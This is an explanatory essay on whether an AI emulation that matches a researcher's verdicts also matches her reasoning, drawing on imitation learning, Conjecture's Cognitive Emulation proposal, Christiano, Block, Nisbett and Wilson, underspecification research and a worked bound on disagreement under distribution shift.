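# Matching an expert's conclusions without matching the reasoning behind them

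## Why anyone would copy a researcher's judgment

An emulation of an expert is a computer system built or trained to judge as that expert would. Given a question, it returns a verdict, meaning a final judgment such as "this proposal will fail" or a score of 4 out of 10. When the expert is a researcher, the questions might be whether an argument holds, which experiment to run next, or whether a plan deserves funding. An emulation can give the same verdicts as the researcher but rely on different evidence, different steps, or different considerations, which are features of the case that could change the verdict if they were changed.

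Much of the interest in copying a researcher's judgment comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Good judgment about unsolved problems is scarce, and a program that had it could run at any hour, in many copies. A contributor to *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion among alignment researchers, considered imitation as a way to speed up progress in philosophy. Some also see imitation as a safety measure, because people know roughly what to expect from a machine that behaves like a particular person.

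### Learning from a record of verdicts

The usual way to make an emulation is imitation learning, in which engineers fit a system to records of what a person did or concluded. Its plainest form is behavior cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure. Engineers collect a dataset of the expert's actions, each paired with the situation that called for it. They choose a loss function, a formula that puts a number on the gap between the system's output and the expert's. Then they adjust the system's parameters until the loss over the whole dataset is as small as they can make it. In symbols, they look for the parameters θ that minimize

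average of L(π_θ(s), a) over all pairs (s, a) in D

where D is the dataset, s a situation, a the expert's action in it, π_θ the system's rule for turning situations into actions, and L the loss.

In robotics, *s* might be a camera image and *a* might be a movement of the robot's arm. For a researcher, *s* might be the text of a research proposal and *a* the verdict on it. The formula leaves out the researcher's reasons unless somebody added them to the data. If a system returns the right verdict on every recorded proposal, its loss is as low as possible, whatever it relied on.

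*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that behavior cloning assumes the expert acts optimally and the data alone reveal the correct action. Neither assumption is safe for a researcher. Some past verdicts were mistakes, and a faithful copy will repeat them. Others depended on something outside the proposal, perhaps a conversation with its author, and the system has to predict those verdicts from whatever the text contains.

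Engineers use the method anyway because it is simple and often works. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that systems trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison failed. Research judgment gives engineers a further reason to imitate, because reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error against a reward, and a usable reward is hard to find. It may take years to find out whether a research plan was good, but the researcher can give an opinion of it the same day.

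The known weakness is that the demonstrations may not cover every situation. A robot that grasps an object slightly off-center ends up in a position that no demonstration included, so it has to guess its next movement. According to *Physical AI*, low error on the demonstrations therefore does not guarantee success at the task, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet. An emulation that judges one proposal at a time does not drift like this, because its last verdict does not change the next proposal. But it can still meet unfamiliar cases when people bring them. A cloned system can fail on those cases even if it predicted the expert well in training, because it may depend on correlations that, according to *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026), need not hold elsewhere.

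### Asking for human-like reasoning

Some alignment researchers want a copy to match the original's reasoning as well as its outputs. In February 2023, the startup Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation*, its main safety proposal, which called for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." A program that wins by searching through millions of positions would fail that standard however well it played.

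Conjecture's sense of "emulation" is thus narrower than the ordinary one, which covers anything trained to reproduce a person's verdicts, but looser than a copy of the brain. Conjecture wanted a "logical" emulation of thought processes. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out a given step, as long as the outputs and effects were those a human mind would logically produce and nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. Conjecture called computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", and proposed to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was used. As a test, it proposed that one should be able to replace the humans in any scheme with emulations without breaking the scheme or drastically changing its behavior.

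The case for copying a researcher's judgment rests on familiarity. People have long experience of how human reasoning goes wrong, and they have built laws and institutions around its limits. That experience would apply to a machine that reasons as people do, but would be little help with one that only performs as well as they do. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* calls the first "human-like" intelligence and the second "human level". Conjecture claimed that people know better where human thinking works tolerably, not that humans are safe by nature or that their thinking holds up well in very strange conditions. The same applies to a single researcher. If her colleagues know that she underrates theoretical work, they can allow for that when they read her reviews, but they can do the same for her emulation only if it shares that bias.

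Conjecture hoped to use such bounded systems to work on alignment itself, but it mostly left out how to build one. It said that it would share few technical details because other developers were racing toward more powerful AI. Readers complained mainly that the proposal contained no concrete method. In *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, three of them asked what the building blocks were, which past work had produced powerful systems that humans could understand, and what would count as an experiment within the program. On the last point they referred to a comment by another reader, Garrett Baker. The part about minimizing Magic seemed central to them and was hardly explained. Someone replied that a follow-up would come within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter asked whether it was still coming.

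Conjecture later added some detail in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023), which describes systems that engineers assemble from components. These systems use language models sparingly and lay out their reasoning steps in language a user can read and edit. The paper also asserts, without evidence, that large language models use a logic entirely different from human thought. By the end of 2024, cognitive emulation had become the fifth and last phase of a longer company plan, which Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They reported a fair amount of work on cognitive emulation already, but wrote that what human cognition is and how to achieve it "will have to wait for another day."

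One milestone in that plan was to distill mathematicians' proof techniques into reusable software, but Leahy and Alfour observed that these techniques spread mostly by word of mouth. If so, much of how an expert reasons is missing from any record that could be used to train a system, which makes a method hard to supply. Conjecture set a worthwhile goal, to match an expert's reasons as well as verdicts, but did not show that anyone can reach it.

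Even human-like reasoning might not make a system safe. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes Connor Leahy, Conjecture's co-founder, conceding in an interview that one could probably make such a system superhumanly intelligent "by just. like, changing variables", at which point the safety argument fails. A reader of the list of questions wondered whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the human range. Human-like reasoning limits a system only if somebody also keeps other quantities, such as speed and number of copies, near human levels.

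### Which imperfect copy is best

A developer might ask only that a machine do what a person would do, without requiring it to have the same reasons. *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls such a machine a "copycat." It predicts what its user would do in its situation, and does that. Christiano explains "in its situation" by imagining the user operating the machine by remote control. If a task is too hard for an unaided person, the machine can imitate a person who has help from another AI system. The appeal is that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do," so it won't plan to take over the world unless its user would.

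A machine will seldom be able to copy a person exactly. In Christiano's example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a human who succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock them over almost exactly as the human does. A robot that always stacks the blocks in 10 seconds never matches the human, because the human never stacks that slowly, while a robot that always fails matches the human in the 5% of trials where the human fails. Constant failure is therefore the better imitation if the goal is to maximize the chance that robot and human do the same thing. It is also better if the goal is to minimize the KL divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions) or to make the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

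The human wants slow, successful stacking but has never demonstrated it. The promise that the machine will do nothing its user wouldn't do has failed, and in this case the user wouldn't want it kept. What the machine does then depends on the rule that ranks the imperfect copies. In his Arbital essay, Christiano falls back on maximization. The machine either works out what the person was trying to achieve and pursues that, or chooses the actions that a rater scores highest as reproductions of the intended behavior. He calls this the only response that researchers really understand, but he is uneasy about it because maximization has problems that imitation was supposed to avoid.

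If an emulation cannot follow some part of a researcher's thinking, it might do best to give no verdict on proposals where that part matters. But the researcher hardly ever abstains, so a score that counts matching verdicts penalizes abstention and rewards guessing. An emulation that shares most of the researcher's considerations also scores no higher than one that shares none, if both match the same number of verdicts. A developer who trains on verdicts has therefore chosen to rank copies without giving any weight to their reasons.

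To repair this, Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* that the human perform the task in a way the machine can imitate. Hugh, a human, always does the task properly and, within that limit, tries to pass for Arthur, a machine. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, a second machine, guesses which of them produced each output. If the game goes well, Arthur ends up able to do whatever both he and Hugh can do in ways that Eva cannot tell apart, which is called the "intersection" of the two. The intersection may be small. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, for example, it contains no way of moving.

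For a researcher, this would mean judging proposals in a way a machine can follow, perhaps with a written checklist. That could make the emulation more dependable, but it would copy the researcher using a checklist and lose whatever she normally notices beyond it.

### Questions the researcher never answered

An emulated researcher is useful for questions the original never answered, since anyone can look up the answers to the others. Yet a developer can check the emulation only against answers the original gave. Holding back some of those answers for testing helps less than one might hope, because the held-back questions come from the same years, the same field and often the same authors as the training cases, and so resemble them. The emulation is mostly valuable for new questions, which differ in kind from the ones used to train and test it.

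A developer could test the emulation by asking the researcher to judge a sample of new proposals. Roboticists do something similar in interactive imitation, where, as *Physical AI* explains, an expert provides supervision in the situations that the learned system actually reaches. But this takes up the time that the emulation was meant to save. Some questions would take the researcher months of work before she had a view, and if she has died or left the field, there will be no new verdicts. So the developer has to infer agreement on unanswered questions from agreement on answered ones. Verdicts alone support that inference only weakly, because many different lines of reasoning fit the same record.

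Even an emulation that matched the researcher's reasons perfectly could fail. The same contributor to *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that humans are unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would be too. A researcher's way of thinking may be wrong for a new kind of problem. But then the emulation would go wrong where the researcher would have, which is a narrower worry than not knowing what it will do.

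### A running example

In an invented example, a researcher reviews alignment proposals, which are plans for making AI systems safer. She mainly checks whether some possible result of the proposed experiment would show that the idea doesn't work. If so, she is inclined to approve the proposal. If its authors could read every possible result as support, she turns it down.

A developer trains an emulation on a researcher's past reviews, using the text of each proposal and her verdict. In those reviews, proposals with experiments that could fail nearly always included interpretability evidence, meaning findings about what happens inside a model as it produces its answers. This was because teams that could look inside their models tended to predict what they would see there, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. The emulation has learned to look for the interpretability evidence.

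One team in the record proposes a training method against deception. It predicts that a particular internal signal will disappear and promises to drop the method if the signal stays. The researcher approves because the prediction could fail, while the emulation approves because the proposal contains interpretability evidence. Another team plans to ask its model whether it is honest, counting a yes as success and a no as a sign that the model needs more training. The researcher rejects this plan because no answer could count against the method, and the emulation rejects it because it includes no interpretability evidence.

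Then a proposal arrives of a kind that is rare in the record. Its authors will test their method on tasks that an outside group has kept secret from them, and they will abandon the method if its failure rate reaches a threshold they set in advance, but they offer no evidence about the model's internals. The researcher would approve the proposal, but the emulation rejects it.

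## What counts as the same reasoning

The researcher and her emulation agreed about the training method against deception and about the plan to ask a model whether it is honest, but they disagreed about the tests on secret tasks. Someone who calls the emulation a good or bad copy could have several kinds of agreement in mind. These can be roughly ordered, starting with the easiest to check.

| What the two judges share | What this requires |
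|---|---|
| Verdicts on a sample | They reach the same verdict on each question in a given set. |
| Verdicts on every possible case | They would reach the same verdict on any question that anyone could ask. |
| Considerations | The same features of a case can change their verdicts. |
| Weights | Each consideration counts for as much with both, and they combine considerations in the same way. |
| Evidence | They consult the same material to find out whether a consideration applies. |
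| Steps | They carry out the same operations in the same order. |

### Where two judges can part

The emulation in the example agrees with the researcher only on a sample. Agreement on every possible case is a stronger demand, since it covers any proposal that anyone could write, including those that nobody ever will. It also implies shared considerations, because if two judges never disagree, any change to a case that flips one verdict flips the other. But judges can share considerations and still disagree. Suppose the researcher and a colleague both look at whether an experiment could fail and at what it costs, but he gives cost more weight. She would approve an expensive experiment that could fail, and he would not. So a higher rung of the ladder is not always more demanding than a lower one. Considerations stand above verdicts because a developer has to do more than count matches to learn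 about them.

Two judges can also differ in their weights without disagreeing on a single proposal. Suppose the researcher gives 2 points to an experiment that could fail, 1 point to a team with relevant experience and 1 point to a low cost, and approves anything with at least 3 points. Her colleague gives 3, 2 and 2 points and approves at 5. With F, E and C standing for the three merits, each equal to 1 if the proposal has it and 0 if not, their rules are

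researcher: approve if 2F + E + C ≥ 3

colleague: approve if 3F + 2E + 2C ≥ 5

The researcher and her colleague both approve a proposal only if its experiment could fail and it has at least one of the other merits. Then the budget grows, and each lowers the bar by a point. An inexperienced team now proposes an expensive experiment that could fail. The researcher gives it 2 points and approves it. Her colleague gives it 3, one short of his new bar, and rejects it. Their weights had always differed, but no decision under the old bars could have shown it. Point systems like these can also predict the decisions of a reviewer who never adds up points, which is why the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic."

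Suppose two reviewers use the same point system, but one reads the experimental plan and the other reads only its summary. They disagree about a proposal whose summary says the researchers will drop the method if it reaches a certain failure rate, although the plan sets no such rate. Strictly, the summary's wording is a consideration for the second reviewer, since changing it would change his verdict. But he would sincerely say that he cares about the experiment and not the summary. His mistake is easier to describe and correct if we treat it as reading the wrong document.

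Two reviewers who both read the plan and award the same points for the same merits can still work in a different order. If one starts with the experiment and the other with the team and the budget, they will agree on every proposal they both finish. But if they are interrupted halfway, only the first reviewer can say whether the experiment could fail.

### The same answers or the same program

Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that thinking is a form of computation, gave cognitive scientists terms for the two ends of this range. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, an archived email discussion, defines two systems as weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same program, with the same internal states along the way. Strongly equivalent systems can run on very different hardware.

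Suppose two programs review proposed experiments, and every possible result of an experiment counts either for an idea or against it. The first program checks the possible results one by one and approves the proposal as soon as it finds one that counts against the idea. The second counts all the results that favor the idea and approves the proposal if the count is less than the total. The programs are weakly equivalent because they return the same verdict on every proposal. But the first stops early when an unfavorable result is near the top of the list, while the second always checks the whole list.

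Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, relates Pylyshyn's distinction to David Marr's three levels of cognitive theory: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same thing, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. Conjecture's "logical" emulation also aims to match the procedure.

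Strong equivalence is hard to establish. A psychologist might time people on different problems, or ask them how they reached their answers, and look for a program that fits. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence cannot decide between rival programs unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. It concludes that research on mental procedures must be done together with research on the brain. If that is right, a developer could not use a researcher's reviews, or even timings of her work, to show that an emulation follows the same steps she does. Considerations are easier to identify, because somebody can change one feature of a proposal and see whether the verdict changes.

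### A machine that looks up its answers

Weak equivalence is closely related to the Turing test, and Dawson (2013) discusses them together in *Mind Body World*. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block wanted to show that no amount of success in such conversations is enough for intelligence. He argued against a generous version of the opposing view, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

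Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that can reply sensibly throughout an hour of typed conversation but, he argues, has no intelligence. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers keeps the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and the machine stores them. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might choose ones that a particular character would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They could use a theory of her psychology to work out exactly what she would say.

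Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

A reviewing machine of this kind would be simpler, because it would need only one verdict for each proposal. It could store a table of every proposal that fits on a page, each with the verdict the researcher would give, and so match her on all of them. It would even share her considerations in the sense defined above, since a proposal rewritten so that its experiment can no longer fail would have a different entry. But the machine would only search for the proposal's exact wording, without weighing anything or consulting any other evidence.

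One objection is that nobody could build such a table, and Block works through the numbers himself. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, the machine needs 10^1500 strings, more than there are particles in the universe. A table of proposals would also be impractical to build, since a page of 500 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 can be filled in 10^1500 ways too, though most would be nonsense.

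Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample defeats such a claim. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but admits that they only delay its explosive growth. A defender of the Turing test could add a requirement that an intelligent system avoid such growth. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system.

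His answer serves his philosophical purpose, but a developer works with machines that people can build. A real emulation lacks the memory to look up every answer in a complete table, so it has to treat many proposals alike because of features they share. It could still rely on the wrong considerations, since checking whether a proposal contains interpretability evidence, for example, takes very little memory.

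### Whether the steps matter once the verdicts match

If an emulation matched the researcher on every possible proposal, anyone who wanted only her verdicts would have no reason to care how it reached them. Block would still deny that a lookup machine was intelligent, but philosophers have disputed even that use of his example. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

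A developer does not need to settle this dispute, because nobody sees an emulation's verdict on every possible case. In the example, the developer could have predicted the failure on the proposal with secret tasks only by knowing what the emulation relied on. Considerations, evidence and steps matter in practice because they help people predict what a system will do in untested cases.

Full agreement at one time might also not last. Block considers the objection that a table recorded last year can't give good answers about this year's news. He replies that a system can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that the programmers could always update the table. This reply is less convincing for a copy of a researcher. She will read new papers and change her mind about some kinds of experiment, and an emulation that once matched her perfectly may not change with her. Knowing how earlier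 arguments persuaded her helps predict how she will respond to new ones.

Block describes another machine, closer to what a developer might want, that contains a description of a person's psychological mechanisms and computes from it what that person would do. He doubts that this machine thinks, since it only manipulates descriptions of somebody else's thinking. Even if he is right, it would track the researcher's considerations, the weights she gives them and the steps in her reasoning, including for unfamiliar proposals. So whether a system thinks is a separate question from whether its verdicts rest on the same reasons as hers.

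### Stated, operative and justifying reasons

The phrase "a judge's reasons" is also ambiguous. Her stated reasons are the ones she says led to her verdict, while her operative reasons are the ones that actually did. Justifying reasons are those that would make the verdict correct, whether or not anyone thought of them.

Suppose the researcher approves a proposal, and her stated reason is that its prediction could fail. If she would have rejected the same text from a team she had never heard of, then the team's reputation was one of her operative reasons, though her review does not mention it. Whether she was right to approve the proposal depends on other considerations, such as whether the experiment would help show if the method works.

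An expert who misreports her reasoning need not be lying. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people often misreport what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had played any part when the interviewers asked about it directly.

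People can miss an influence even when they remember it well. In another of the studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to bring a particular answer to mind. The pair "ocean-moon," for example, was meant to make students think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

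A third study is closer to the situation of a reviewer. Students watched an interview with a teacher with a European accent, who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and mostly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They said these traits had made them like him less. But the traits were essentially the same in both versions, so the dislike must have come first. A reviewer could make the same mistake by thinking she disliked a proposal's authors because of its flaws, when she saw the flaws because she disliked the authors.

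Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their responses by consulting general theories about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing what actually did. Their best evidence is a study in which 152 students read a harrowing episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the episode, but 86% of those who read it said that it had increased the impact. Students whose version lacked the description predicted almost the same effect. This similarity suggests that reading the description gave students no special insight into its influence.

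On this account, people's explanations are accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and is the sort of thing people would expect to matter. Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better at predicting the effects than the participants were at reporting them. They conceded that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that participants may sometimes have been right that some other influence mattered more.

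Critics wanted more than these concessions. In an early reply, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They urged researchers to ask when people have access to their own reasoning, instead of whether they have it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's paper perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no experimental program that continued its work.

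*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) criticizes the use of the stockings study against introspection, arguing that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might correctly describe how she compared the stockings and chose a pair without knowing that its position had influenced the comparison. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it does little to help someone who wants to copy the shopper. If moving a pair of stockings could change her choice, position was a consideration, however well she described her deliberation.

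Choosing stockings also differs from judging research proposals, because shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the identical pairs, while a reviewer usually has several reasons to prefer one proposal. Whether an experiment could fail is easy to notice and plainly relevant, so by Nisbett and Wilson's account the researcher is probably right that it influences her judgment. She is more likely to miss influences that nobody would expect to matter, such as a proposal's place in the pile.

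### Copying the explanations

Because verdicts leave out reasons, a developer might add the researcher's written explanations to the training data. The emulation would learn to produce explanations like hers. But if she writes partly from a general theory of what makes a proposal good, the emulation could learn that theory and still miss whatever else influenced her. The students who had never read about the crib gave much the same account of its effect as those who had. Similarly, a fluent explanation in the researcher's style is evidence that the emulation has learned what she would say, but it could have learned that without learning why she decided as she did. The explanation also may not reveal what produced the emulation's own verdict.

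When an expert's stated reasons differ from the actual ones, the developer has to choose which to copy. If the researcher favors well-known teams without realizing it, an emulation that follows her explanations will mispredict her verdicts on unknown teams, though it might also be a fairer reviewer. An emulation that matches her verdicts more closely will reproduce the favoritism, and may explain it in her words as a concern with experiments that could fail.

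The same problem arises in evaluating the moral judgment of AI systems. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that existing evaluations put too much weight on whether a model reaches the right verdict and too little on the quality of its reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that several models did worse than humans on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant features among other details. A model that judges well when given the morally relevant features may be unable to find them itself, and a test that always supplies them would miss this.

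Other researchers have tried to score the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the procedure of a model's moral reasoning as well as its outcome. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) revisits the pessimistic conclusions of recent work, including a study that collected human-written scoring guides for 1,000 cases. An evaluator can use a scoring guide to check whether a model mentioned the right considerations. But the guide applies to what the model wrote, so a good score is mainly evidence about the reasons the model stated. It is evidence about the reasons that led to the model's conclusion only if they match the stated ones.

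### What prediction, auditing and trust require

To predict the researcher's verdicts on familiar proposals, an emulation only needs to agree with her on a sample. To predict her verdicts on new kinds of proposal, it needs the considerations that actually affect her decisions, including any she would be embarrassed to admit, and the weight she gives each one. It also needs to use the same evidence, at least where different sources might conflict. The order of its steps hardly matters for this purpose.

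An auditor might instead want to know why the emulation turned down a particular proposal, and whether someone should overrule it. She needs to see the evidence it used and the steps it actually took, in a form she can follow, even if they aren't the researcher's steps. A point score that the researcher never used would be easy to audit, provided that it really produced the verdict, while a faithful copy of the researcher's intuition might be very hard to audit.

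Whether people should trust an emulation depends on what they are trusting it to do. If a funder relies on it because he trusts the researcher, it has to share the considerations and weights that earned her that trust. If he relies on it to be right, those considerations also have to justify the verdicts, so a perfect copy of any favoritism of hers would not help. He doesn't need every step to match in either case. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds turn out to work by quite different mechanisms, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. Similarly, a funder can accept an emulation that checks in some unfamiliar way whether an experiment could fail. But he has good reason not to trust one that never checks this, even if it has matched the researcher on every proposal so far.

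## Why the same verdicts fit many lines of reasoning

A long run of agreement with the researcher is some evidence that an emulation will agree with her again, and a funder might fairly ask how much. The main reason for caution is an underdetermination argument, meaning an argument that the evidence leaves more than one answer open. It has three premises:

1. A finite record of verdicts fits several different rules.
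2. Those rules give different verdicts on some cases outside the record.
3. New questions include more of those cases than familiar questions did.

If all three are true, the emulation's agreement with the researcher on the record does not establish that they will agree on new questions, though they might still agree on all of them.

### Testing the premises

Many rules can fit the same record of verdicts. Suppose a developer describes each proposal by ten yes-or-no features, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, possible descriptions. A record of 200 reviews covers at most 200 of them. A rule can give either verdict on each of the remaining 824 or more, so at least 2^824 rules match the record.

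Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and just as many fit the record of a human colleague, whom people predict well enough. They can guess which of the matching rules a colleague uses because his training and mind are similar to theirs, but they can't assume that similarity in an emulation. The premise matters in practice only if ordinary training produces different rules from the same record.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many systems that do equally well on held-out cases from the training domain. In systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they varied something that should not matter, such as the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices made during training. Scores on ordinary held-out cases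 stayed about the same, but scores on stress tests, which used specially designed inputs, varied from one system to the next. So even if one of the top-scoring systems relies on the right considerations, a developer who looks only at scores on ordinary cases can't tell which one it is.

The second premise, that the rules give different verdicts somewhere outside the record, isn't true of every pair of rules. The researcher and her colleague gave different points to the same three merits, yet under their original bars they could never have disagreed about a proposal. Such differences don't matter to someone who only wants to predict verdicts, but the stress tests show that many others do. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that trains several models to perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere, and concludes that familiar data are not a reliable guide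 for choosing a model to use on other data. It also warns that when many models fit, a good score on unfamiliar data may be an accident. A developer whose emulation does well on one batch of new proposals has learned something about that batch, but perhaps not much about how the emulation will do on the next.

The third premise is the least secure, because it depends on which questions people will ask. There are two reasons to expect it to hold. The researcher's two features went together because of how certain teams worked, and habits like that change. Users also have little need for an emulation in cases where every plausible rule gives the same verdict. But the two features could also start to go together more often. If every serious team combined interpretability evidence with experiments that could fail, and weak proposals had neither, the emulation would agree with the researcher more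 often than before, but only because the features coincided.

### The same two rules in a different mix

Suppose the researcher and the emulation each judge proposals by a single feature, but not the same one. They agree whenever a proposal has both features or neither. If that is true of 95% of past proposals but only 60% of new ones, their agreement falls from 95% to 60%, even though neither has changed its rule.

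A developer would probably notice a shortcut this crude. With a true agreement rate of 95%, a sample of 200 cases would typically contain about ten disagreements, and the chance of none is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. The developer might attribute the disagreements to the researcher's own inconsistency, but would at least see them. A shortcut that matches the relevant feature in 99.5% of past cases is much harder to catch, because it would produce no disagreements in 200 cases more than a third of the time.

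In general, if the emulation disagrees with the researcher on a share *d* of familiar questions, the chance of 200 straight agreements is

(1 − d)^200

The chance of 200 straight agreements falls to 5% when the disagreement rate *d* is about 1.5%. After 200 agreements without a miss, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that disagreement on familiar questions is below about 1.5%. This assumes that the 200 cases are a random sample of familiar questions and that the developer kept them out of training. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a test like this supports a guarantee only about further cases from the same source.

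### How far familiar agreement carries over

The developer can say something about new questions by comparing the two mixes. Sort all questions into kinds. For each kind *k*, let p_k be its share of familiar questions, q_k its share of new ones, and d_k the rate at which emulation and researcher disagree within it. Then

familiar disagreement = sum of p_k × d_k

new disagreement = sum of q_k × d_k

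Let C be the largest value of q_k / p_k, which is the largest ratio by which any kind is more common among the new questions. No q_k can exceed C × p_k, so each term in the second sum is at most C times the matching term in the first. It follows that

new disagreement ≤ C × familiar disagreement

In the running example, the two features disagree on 5% of proposals in the old mix and 40% in the new one. C is therefore 8. The bound, 8 × 5% = 40%, equals the new rate of disagreement because all the disagreement lies in the kind of proposal that became more common.

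Suppose that, after the clean run of 200 agreements, one kind of proposal makes up 1% of the old questions and 20% of the new ones, and no other kind's share grows by a larger factor. Then C is 20, and disagreement on the new questions could be as high as 20 × 1.5% = 30%. To lower that bound to 5%, the developer would need about 1,200 agreements without a miss, which may be more reviews than the researcher has ever written. With only 200 agreements, the bound exceeds 100% when C is above 67, so it is uninformative. If a kind of proposal never appeared among the familiar questions, its p_k is zero and there is no bound.

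Even a usable bound assumes that the rate of disagreement within each kind is the same in the old and new questions. The developer must therefore sort proposals finely enough to separate those that the two judges treat differently. Sorting them by length, for example, would give a reassuringly small C but miss the shift that matters. The developer already needs some idea of what the researcher and the emulation rely on to choose the right kinds.

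### A welfare benefit with six conditions

An early experiment shows that a neural network can score well while missing whole considerations. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) asked whether neural networks could learn to decide legal cases from past decisions, and whether their success would show that they had found an acceptable basis for deciding. He invented the law himself, because he could not have checked the networks' basis in a real field that nobody fully understands.

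His fictional benefit helped pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

1. The applicant had reached pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant had paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The applicant was the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant was not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant had no more than £3,000 in capital.
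6. The hospital was within a set distance if the patient was staying there, and beyond it if the patient was an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of which met every condition. The rest fell into six equal groups, each built to fail a particular condition, with the other details filled in at random. Each case contained the 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between input and output), and tested them on 2,000 new cases from the same program. The networks decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the cases correctly, respectively.

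He then checked whether the networks applied each condition. To test the effect of age, he made up applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their ages from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers classified nearly all of them as eligible, including small children. The network with three layers, which was the least accurate, did respond to age and sex, but it classified people as eligible far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. None of the networks properly accounted for distance. They had passed the test while treating one or two of the six conditions as if everybody met them.

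Bench-Capon explained the high scores by counting. Of the 1,200 ineligible applicants, 800 were built to fail one of the four conditions that the networks had learned. The other 400 were built to fail on age or distance, but their remaining details were random, so most also failed another condition. If each learned condition rules out half of those remaining, the number still undetected falls from 400 to 200, 100, 50 and finally 25. A network that had learned only those four conditions would misclassify about 25 of the 2,400 cases, an accuracy of about 98.95%.

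As a simplified illustration, suppose half of all applicants are eligible and, among the rest, every combination of failures is equally common, as it would be if each condition failed independently half the time. Six conditions can fail in 63 combinations. A network that ignores the age condition is wrong only when age is the sole failure, which is 1 of the 63. Since only half the applicants are ineligible, this lowers accuracy by 1/126, or about 0.8 percentage points. If the network also ignores distance, it is wrong when an applicant fails on age alone, distance alone, or only those two. This lowers accuracy by a total of 3/126, or about 2.4 percentage points.

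If the mix changes so that each ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition, ignoring one condition lowers accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and ignoring two lowers it by 16.7. Each kind of single failure is 10.5 times as common as before, so the bound derived above allows up to 25% disagreement.

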